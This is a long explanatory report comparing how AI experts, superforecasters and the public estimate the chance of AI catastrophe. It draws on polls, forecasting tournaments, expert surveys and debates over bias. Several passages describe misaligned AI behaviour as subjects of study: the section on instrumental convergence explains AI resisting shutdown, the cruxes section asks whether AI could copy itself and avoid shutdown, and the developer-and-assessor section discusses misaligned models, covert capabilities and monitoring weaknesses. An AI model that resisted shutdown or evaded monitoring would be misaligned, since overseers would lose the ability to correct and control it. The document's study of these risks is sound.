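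The new format isn't necessarily more accurate than the old one. Someone who has just read that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may assume, without thinking about AI, that extinction must be much rarer. Either format could mislead, so a layperson's stated probability of extinction is weak evidence of what they believe. The format can't explain why the tournament's AI experts gave higher figures than its superforecasters, since both groups forecast under the same rules.

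### What the public says

Polls of the public usually offer verbal answers instead of probabilities. In September 2026 the London firm Public First polled 2,064 Americans for *Politico* about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk.

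In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival.

These results are compatible even if nobody changed their mind between polls. A person who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity could tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned and Public First that the risk is moderate, but tell YouGov that this outcome isn't likely. None of the three majorities can be converted into an average probability. The *Politico* poll took place within a week of a researcher's widely reported resignation over safety at AI companies, which may have raised its figures. However, the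 YouGov poll had found a majority almost a year earlier.

One group of laypeople gave numerical estimates before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, in response to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean was 50.5 percent, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question differed slightly from the original by asking about "unimpeded" AI advances and offering ranges to choose from. AI had also improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

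### Worry, regulation and probability

People who worry more about AI don't always give higher probabilities of disaster. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States and 5,410 American adults in 2024 and published the comparison in 2025. Among the public, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of the experts. Seventeen percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 percent of the experts. Pew didn't ask either group for the probability of a catastrophe.

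LEAP asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The table combines the answers with two results from a survey a few weeks earlier, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| LEAP question, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42% |
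| Median chance of the AI disaster by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year when AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public was the least optimistic about AI but also gave the lowest chance of a disaster, while superforecasters were the most optimistic and gave the highest. This may be partly because the public expected slower progress, and weaker AI can do less good or harm. People can also dislike a technology for reasons unrelated to mass death. For example, two thirds of the public respondents in LEAP thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

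LEAP's public sample was more optimistic than Pew's, perhaps because most of its members had put a lot of effort into earlier forecasting studies. Weighting them to match the population by age, sex and income doesn't make them typical in other ways.

Whether the superforecasters were more or less worried than the experts depends on the size of the disaster. In 2026 they thought an event that kills 50 people was more likely than the experts did, but in 2022 they thought extinction was much less likely than the experts did. A single ranking of groups from least to most worried would hide this difference.

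Experts and the public are closer on regulation. In the Pew surveys, 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of experts were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. In the *Politico* poll, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In another recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

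Someone can support a slowdown and still think catastrophe is unlikely. A 5 percent chance of extinction means about 400 million expected deaths, which could justify a delay despite its drawbacks. And someone who thinks the risk is high may oppose a pause because they expect less careful developers to ignore it.

### Who has predicted AI progress better?

Forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked yet, but some forecasts of AI's abilities can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be resolved, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament. Three were about language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which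 happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. However, the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

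The experts' advantage may also come partly from general optimism about technology. Experts and superforecasters both expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Across all the questions whose answers are known, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and educated members of the public did far worse than either. But the typical individual forecaster was no more accurate than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

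LEAP's first forecasts have already proved too low on mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, which is harder than the tiers in the forecasts.

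The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 20 percent chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

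Some of the low forecasts on this question reflected the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's ability. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and several panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. But others had wrongly argued that current AI couldn't produce the new ideas such a proof would need.

Even forecasts for a few months ahead have been too cautious. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result until then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

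A more worried group did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter, with what happened that year. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They overestimated the result on a test of software repairs (88 percent against an actual 80.9) and underestimated it on a test of hacking skills (62 percent against 82).

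This doesn't prove that worried people forecast AI better than others do. They forecast only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed and looked up to three years ahead. Within the group, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

AI researchers' longer forecasts have moved quickly too. In 2022, their median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Given a 13-year shift in one year, the 2022 estimate can't have been very reliable.

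### Why predicting capabilities isn't predicting catastrophe

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's questions about the next three years had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the less accurate ones.

Forecasts of AI capabilities and forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on different judgments. The chance of an AI catastrophe is roughly the chance that very powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a sceptic puts these at 50 and 2 percent, which gives an overall chance of 1 percent, and a worried researcher puts them at 90 and 20 percent, which gives 18 percent. If very powerful AI then arrives, the sceptic was the worse forecaster of capabilities. But its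 arrival raises the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe only to 2 percent, and the researcher's to 20 percent. Their estimates still differ by a factor of ten because they disagree about what such an AI would do.

Progress on benchmarks is still relevant. The LEAP experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher if progress was rapid than if it was slow, so someone who has underestimated the speed of progress has reason to raise their estimate of the risk. How far to raise it depends on the second judgment, which benchmarks don't test.

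Forecasters can predict AI's test scores fairly well and still misjudge even its ordinary effects. Epoch AI's forecasters were roughly right about most benchmarks, but they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the biological, chemical and nuclear dangers from its models to "high" that year, which the forecasters had given only a 30 percent chance.

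Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't settle the matter soon either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Spread evenly over the century, the experts' figure comes to about 0.3 percent a year. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 97 percent if the experts were right and 99.98 percent if the sceptics were, so such a decade would be little evidence for either side.

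The smaller disaster that LEAP asked about could test the forecasts sooner. The experts' answers imply about a 15 percent chance that it will happen by 2031. But forecasters thought errors in critical infrastructure were among its most likely causes, and a power failure that kills 50 people would be little evidence of whether AI could kill everyone.

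## What distinguishes AI experts who expect catastrophe from those who do not?

AI experts who worry about catastrophe tend to know the literature on AI safety better than those who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts what they knew about safety research and what they believed about the risks. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

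Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. Very few of those who replied were safety researchers, and most of these came from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field himself was taking part. The published percentages fit 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers, but the averages in the table fit only if there were seven safety researchers.

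Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
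| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three groups gave similar answers about whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they disagreed much more about whether people could switch the AI off. Academics and people in industry answered most questions alike. The industry group had only 14 people, so chance could easily explain a gap of 0.3 points.

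Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that we could turn it off and that others exaggerate the risks. People who expected it to act as an agent, with drives of its own, tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Beliefs also varied with whether and when respondents wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Doubting that an off switch would work is a good reason to oppose AGI, but wanting AGI may also make it easier to believe the switch would work.

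### Which comes first, reading or worry?

Instrumental convergence is a central idea in AI safety. It is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. An AI that is searching for a malaria drug and an AI that is trading shares would both fail if someone switched them off, so resisting shutdown would serve either goal. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

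People who were more familiar with the idea were less inclined to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (-0.23) and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. The difference was starker for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew this term well or fairly well, only 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

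That comparison depends on very few people. About 20 respondents knew the term, so 15 percent is three of them. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with the statement, because their average was 1.29. If all seven were among the 20, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23 percent. Leaving out the safety researchers would then remove about a third of the gap.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, just as believers in astrology are probably more likely than others to learn its vocabulary. Field also asked people to rate their own familiarity with a few terms rather than testing what they knew. General knowledge of AI doesn't seem to produce worry, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less than others about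 technical machine learning.

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading warnings about AI makes people more concerned. He randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. With fewer than 30 people per reading and about five minutes to read, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

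An hour of argument led some newcomers at the Harvard event to raise their estimates of AI risk. The speaker, Nate Soares, is the president of MIRI and co-wrote both the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the study of the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 people, out of about 180 in the audience, who answered both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

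Before Soares spoke, people who knew more about the arguments didn't give higher estimates than people who knew less. This counts against a simple link between knowledge and worry, at least in this self-selected audience. Some may have raised their estimates after the talk because they had just heard what the speaker wanted them to think, and the researchers didn't check whether the change lasted.

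### Eighty hours of argument

Sceptics who study the case for worry in depth don't necessarily accept it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to understand one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the organisers gave the sceptics readings on AI risk and arranged question sessions with specialists. They also held about 35 hour-long video calls in which people from opposite sides had to summarise each other's views, which they generally did well.

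The table gives the median answers. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for a million years.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
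| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project's arguments therefore changed estimates even less than the table suggests.

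Both sides agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' figures imply a roughly 0.13 percent chance that it would cause one by 2100 if it arrived, and the worried experts' figures about 23 percent. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

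Part of the disagreement was about timing. The worried experts expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over 1,000 years. The two sides' estimates for the full 1,000 years were fairly close, though the question about that period also covered outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the worried experts would be reassured if it did not. Yet they calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

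The remaining differences went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried experts started from the history of other species, many of which died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The two groups chose different past cases to learn from, which has little to do with the attitudes to equality and authority that divide people over nuclear power. People who compare AI with the arrival of humans will expect catastrophe, rather than expecting society to adapt as it did to earlier inventions.

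We can't tell from this project how common such stubbornness is among AI experts, because the organisers chose people who disagreed and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers found the worried participants through effective altruists and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Each side also thought it would be very informative if its own peers changed their minds. Relying on peers in this way could be a sensible use of their knowledge, but a group whose members all wait for one another may change its views slowly.

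The word "sceptic" can mislead, too. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Liking AI and fearing it

If AI experts use the affect heuristic, those who see more benefit in AI should see less risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and through lists of authors and speakers, and 77 of the experts were from Germany. Each participant rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and on how good or bad they were overall. The scenarios ranged from AI that makes medical diagnoses to AI that destroys humanity.

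On average, the experts rated the scenarios as less risky than the public did (19 against 35, on a scale from -100 to 100) and more beneficial (15 against -5). In both groups, people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, but the correlation was much weaker among the experts (-0.30) than among the public (-0.64).

Part of this correlation may come from the study's design. Someone who drew many grim scenarios would give high ratings for risk and low ones for benefit even if they judged each scenario perfectly. But this problem affected both groups, and the experts distinguished more sharply between good and bad scenarios, so if anything it should have strengthened their correlation more than the public's. The affect heuristic could therefore explain some of the experts' ratings, but it probably explains more of the public's.

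The experts also gave risk less weight than the public did when judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall. A risk rating 10 points higher went with an overall rating 3.6 points lower among the public and 2.0 points lower among the experts. A benefit rating 10 points higher went with an overall rating 7.0 points higher among the public and 6.2 points higher among the experts. If a change made an AI system seem 20 points riskier and 10 points more beneficial, the public's overall rating would barely move (-7.2 + 7.0), while the experts' would rise by about 2 points. People who agree about an AI system's risks and benefits can therefore still disagree about whether to welcome it.

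The experts in Brauner and colleagues' sample were mostly unworried about extinction. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, on a scale where -100 means "will not happen". Their average for "destroys humanity" was -76, compared with -20 among the public. For AI that humans can no longer control, experts averaged -24 and the public 18. These figures are rough because only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The study compared experts with the public, not worried experts with calm ones, so it can't show whether feelings about AI explain why some experts expect catastrophe.

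### Employer, sex, country and politics

Pew's survey of American AI experts shows differences by employer and sex in attitudes to AI rather than in estimates of catastrophe. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. This gap resembles the one among toxicologists and has the same possible causes, including self-selection and pay. Sixty-three percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36 percent of female experts.

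In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked about catastrophe more directly, in a survey of researchers who work on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. Thirty-six percent thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Among women, 46 percent did. Women who study AI may therefore see more danger in it than their male colleagues do, as women who study nuclear technology and toxicology often did in their own fields. But "plausible" could mean a chance of 1 percent or 30 percent, and the survey covered only one branch of AI.

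The best-known result on differences between countries is a decade old and concerns timing. When Katja Grace and colleagues first surveyed AI researchers, in 2016, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within about 30 years, while North Americans expected it to take 74 years. A researcher who expects such machines sooner has more reason to worry about them this century, but may also expect them to be safe.

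Neither Field nor Brauner and colleagues reported their experts' politics, so their surveys can't show whether politics affects AI experts' views as it affects nanoscientists' views on regulation. Brauner's team asked experts for their country and branch of AI but didn't use the answers to compare them.

### A developer and its outside assessor

If working for an AI company makes people see less danger, we would expect a company to rate its own models as safer than outsiders do. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, to be low. In February it had called the risk very low. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would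 probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

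People who agree about the risk from today's AI for different reasons can disagree widely about the risk from next year's. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, a 5 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. An assessor puts the same three chances at 20, 0.2 and 50 percent. Both get an overall risk of 0.02 percent. If the next model is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the company's estimate rises to 0.4 percent and the assessor's to 10 percent.

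METR has also been the more worried side in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating for the danger from AI that automates AI research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

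We would expect a difference in this direction if Anthropic's staff were inclined to see their own work as safe. But METR studies catastrophic risks from AI, so it may attract people who already worry about them. Anthropic also knew more about its models than the reviewers did. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of the company's report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

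METR was also not a complete outsider. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it did neither. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. If those ties softened METR's judgment, a reviewer without them would have disagreed with Anthropic even more. But the ties could also have made METR's judgment harsher, because many people at Anthropic worry about AI too.

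### Leaders who warn about their own products

The leaders of several AI companies have said that their technology could kill everyone, whereas tobacco companies denied that smoking was dangerous. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that some industry researchers and leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. One of them, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026.

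The simplest explanation for why some AI developers warn of catastrophe is that they believe it could happen. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to sell at the time. Someone who believes this might still build AI because he expects others to build it anyway and thinks he would be more careful.

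Critics suspect that experts who warn of catastrophe have a commercial motive. An editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Talk of extinction can also draw attention away from harms that AI products already cause. A commercial motive explains less well why scientists such as Russell, a Berkeley professor who does not run a company that sells AI models, have warned of the same danger. Nor does it easily explain why some company leaders ask governments to regulate them, unless they expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more.

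Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what its leaders believe than statements are. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The slowdown presumably delayed products, but a company whose models have misbehaved in public has a commercial reason to fix them, whether or not its leaders fear extinction. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is just as hard to interpret. He presented it as a way for others to check the company's promises, while Gyges thought relying on METR for this looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

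A leader can also have both motives. A leader who sincerely believes his company is the most careful will want rules that hold back its rivals, and so will a leader who cares only about profit.

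## Whose estimates of AI catastrophe do the findings discredit?

Some writers think that people who expect an AI catastrophe are showing the same fear of new technology that psychologists found in the 1970s. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People overrate hazards that are new, dreaded and hard to control.
2. AI catastrophe is a hazard of this kind.
3. So estimates of AI catastrophe are too high, and we should discount them.

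Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), by a psychologist, calls worry about AI "a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology". On this account, our ancestors survived by being wary of strangers, and we now feel the same wariness towards aliens, ghosts and AI. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, comes close to this view in an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*. He writes that "Doomsday is hot" and includes robots that will enslave us in a growing list of supposed menaces. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) is milder, and offers a framework for reducing "threat perceptions of AI" while managing its risks.

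Others think bias makes people too calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* that "risks of human extinction may tend to be underestimated", because humanity has never experienced an extinction. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, makes the same point under the heading "The end of the world has never happened". Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, describe a related argument that people focus on risks with memorable historical examples and so neglect new ones.

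### Do people overrate dreaded hazards?

Most of the evidence for the first premise consists of ratings. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) has the largest collection, covering 1,004 hazards. Nine qualities, including dread, newness and lack of control, accounted for about 82 percent of the variation in the hazards' average risk ratings. But a high rating doesn't mean that people think a hazard is likely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people greatly dread but consider fairly unlikely.

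*Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that when Americans rated COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, the usual nine scales did not always form the two familiar dimensions of dread and unknown risk. Researchers first found that pattern with hazards such as reactors and pesticides, and it would be rash to assume that AI must fit it.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities instead in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause within about a century was 5 percent among 185 Americans and 15 percent among 143 Chinese participants. The 80 experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had given 6 percent. If dread greatly inflated laypeople's probabilities, we would expect the typical American to give a much higher figure than the experts, unless something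 had also inflated the experts' figure. But the Americans' mean was 20 percent, so dread may have greatly inflated the estimates of a minority.

The best support for the first premise is the finding that people overestimate deaths from rare causes such as botulism. But people can also be too calm about rare disasters. Yudkowsky cites research finding that people who live on flood plains often refuse heavily subsidised insurance and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Perhaps people overrate rare dangers they often hear about and underrate those they have never seen. If so, the direction of any bias about AI is uncertain, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe but many people have watched one in a film. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, but he also thought films might reassure people, because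 they end with the world being saved.

### Does AI catastrophe fit the profile?

Human extinction would obviously be fatal, catastrophic and involuntary, but the second premise supports the argument only if thinking about AI catastrophe also arouses dread. Hussain and colleagues included "artificial intelligence" among the hazards they studied, but someone rating the term may have been thinking of a chatbot or a driverless car. Other research on how people perceive AI's risks has concentrated on health, consumer behaviour and finance, according to *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025).

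Polls suggest that many people fear other things more than AI catastrophe. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a 2023 YouGov poll that asked respondents to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, in which 55 percent chose nuclear war, 38 percent climate change and about 17 percent AI. The Swiss research programme DIZH reports that in experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants worried more about immediate harms such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Yudkowsky thought extinction was too large and abstract to move people. He had noticed that people who would be horrified to hear their child had cancer could discuss the end of humanity "with perfect calm", though he offered this only as an anecdote.

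Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A technology that really could kill everyone would also be new, dreaded and hard to control, so these traits don't show whether the danger is real. Yudkowsky, who wrote his chapter to publicise such biases, warned against using them to win arguments: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" *Irrational AI-nxiety* also makes factual claims, including that AI "will have whatever emotions we wish to give it", but whether that is true doesn't depend on why people are afraid.

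Psychologists have also found errors that could affect both warnings and reassurances. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and gave higher probabilities, although adding an event can't make the combination more likely. A detailed story about how AI kills everyone could mislead people in the same way.

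A detailed account of how AI will stay safe can also be too convincing, because people tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. Suppose AI will be safe only if seven independent precautions all work, and each has a 90 percent chance of working. Someone who considers them one at a time may feel confident, but the chance that all seven work is only 48 percent.

### The arithmetic of a biased warning

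How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how likely the source is to give it when the danger is real, compared with when it isn't. Suppose someone thinks a new technology has a 5 percent chance of being catastrophically dangerous, and then an expert warns about it. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 50 would be dangerous. The table compares a careful expert, who warns about 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 20 percent of the safe ones, with two others.

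| Source | Warnings about the 50 dangerous technologies | Warnings about the 950 safe ones | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert (80% and 20%) | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Biased expert (80% and 60%) | 40 | 570 | 6.6% |
| Expert who always warns | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The careful expert gives 230 warnings, of which 40, or 17 percent, are correct. The biased expert gives 610 warnings, of which the same 40, or about 7 percent, are correct. A warning from someone who would have given it regardless is no evidence, so whoever hears it should still think the chance is 5 percent.

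Bias alone doesn't push the estimate below 5 percent. A warning would do that only if the expert were more likely to warn about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. Someone who had raised their estimate to 17 percent and then learned that the expert always warns should go back to 5 percent, not to zero.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If a scientist who would have spoken up about a danger says there isn't one, that is a good reason to worry less. If a company would call its product safe whatever its tests had found, its reassurance is no reason to worry more or less. A statement that goes against the speaker's bias, such as a warning from someone who would rather believe the technology is safe, deserves more weight than usual.

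The number of experts who agree can also mislead. A second careful expert who independently reaches the same conclusion raises the chance of danger from 17 to 46 percent, but one who only repeats the first leaves it at 17 percent. Fifty safety researchers who learned the same arguments from the same few books therefore provide much less evidence than 50 independent warnings would. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed their forecasts with one another, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

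Nobody knows the right percentages to put in the table. Measuring how often AI safety researchers warn about safe technologies would require their judgments of many technologies whose outcomes are known. Psychological research can suggest the direction of a bias but rarely provides the numbers needed to correct for it.

### The public

Several studies have found weaknesses in the public's judgments about AI or extinction. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, laypeople who saw more risk in AI scenarios tended to see less benefit. The probabilities that laypeople give also depend heavily on how researchers ask for them, as the results with the "1 in X" format showed.

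Coleman and colleagues found another sign of this in an experiment. They gave randomly chosen participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the chance of an outcome by its importance. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent with the training and 12 percent without it. The training seems to have been about how to reason, not how likely extinction is. But it used an unlikely volcanic eruption as an example, which may have suggested that disasters are improbable.

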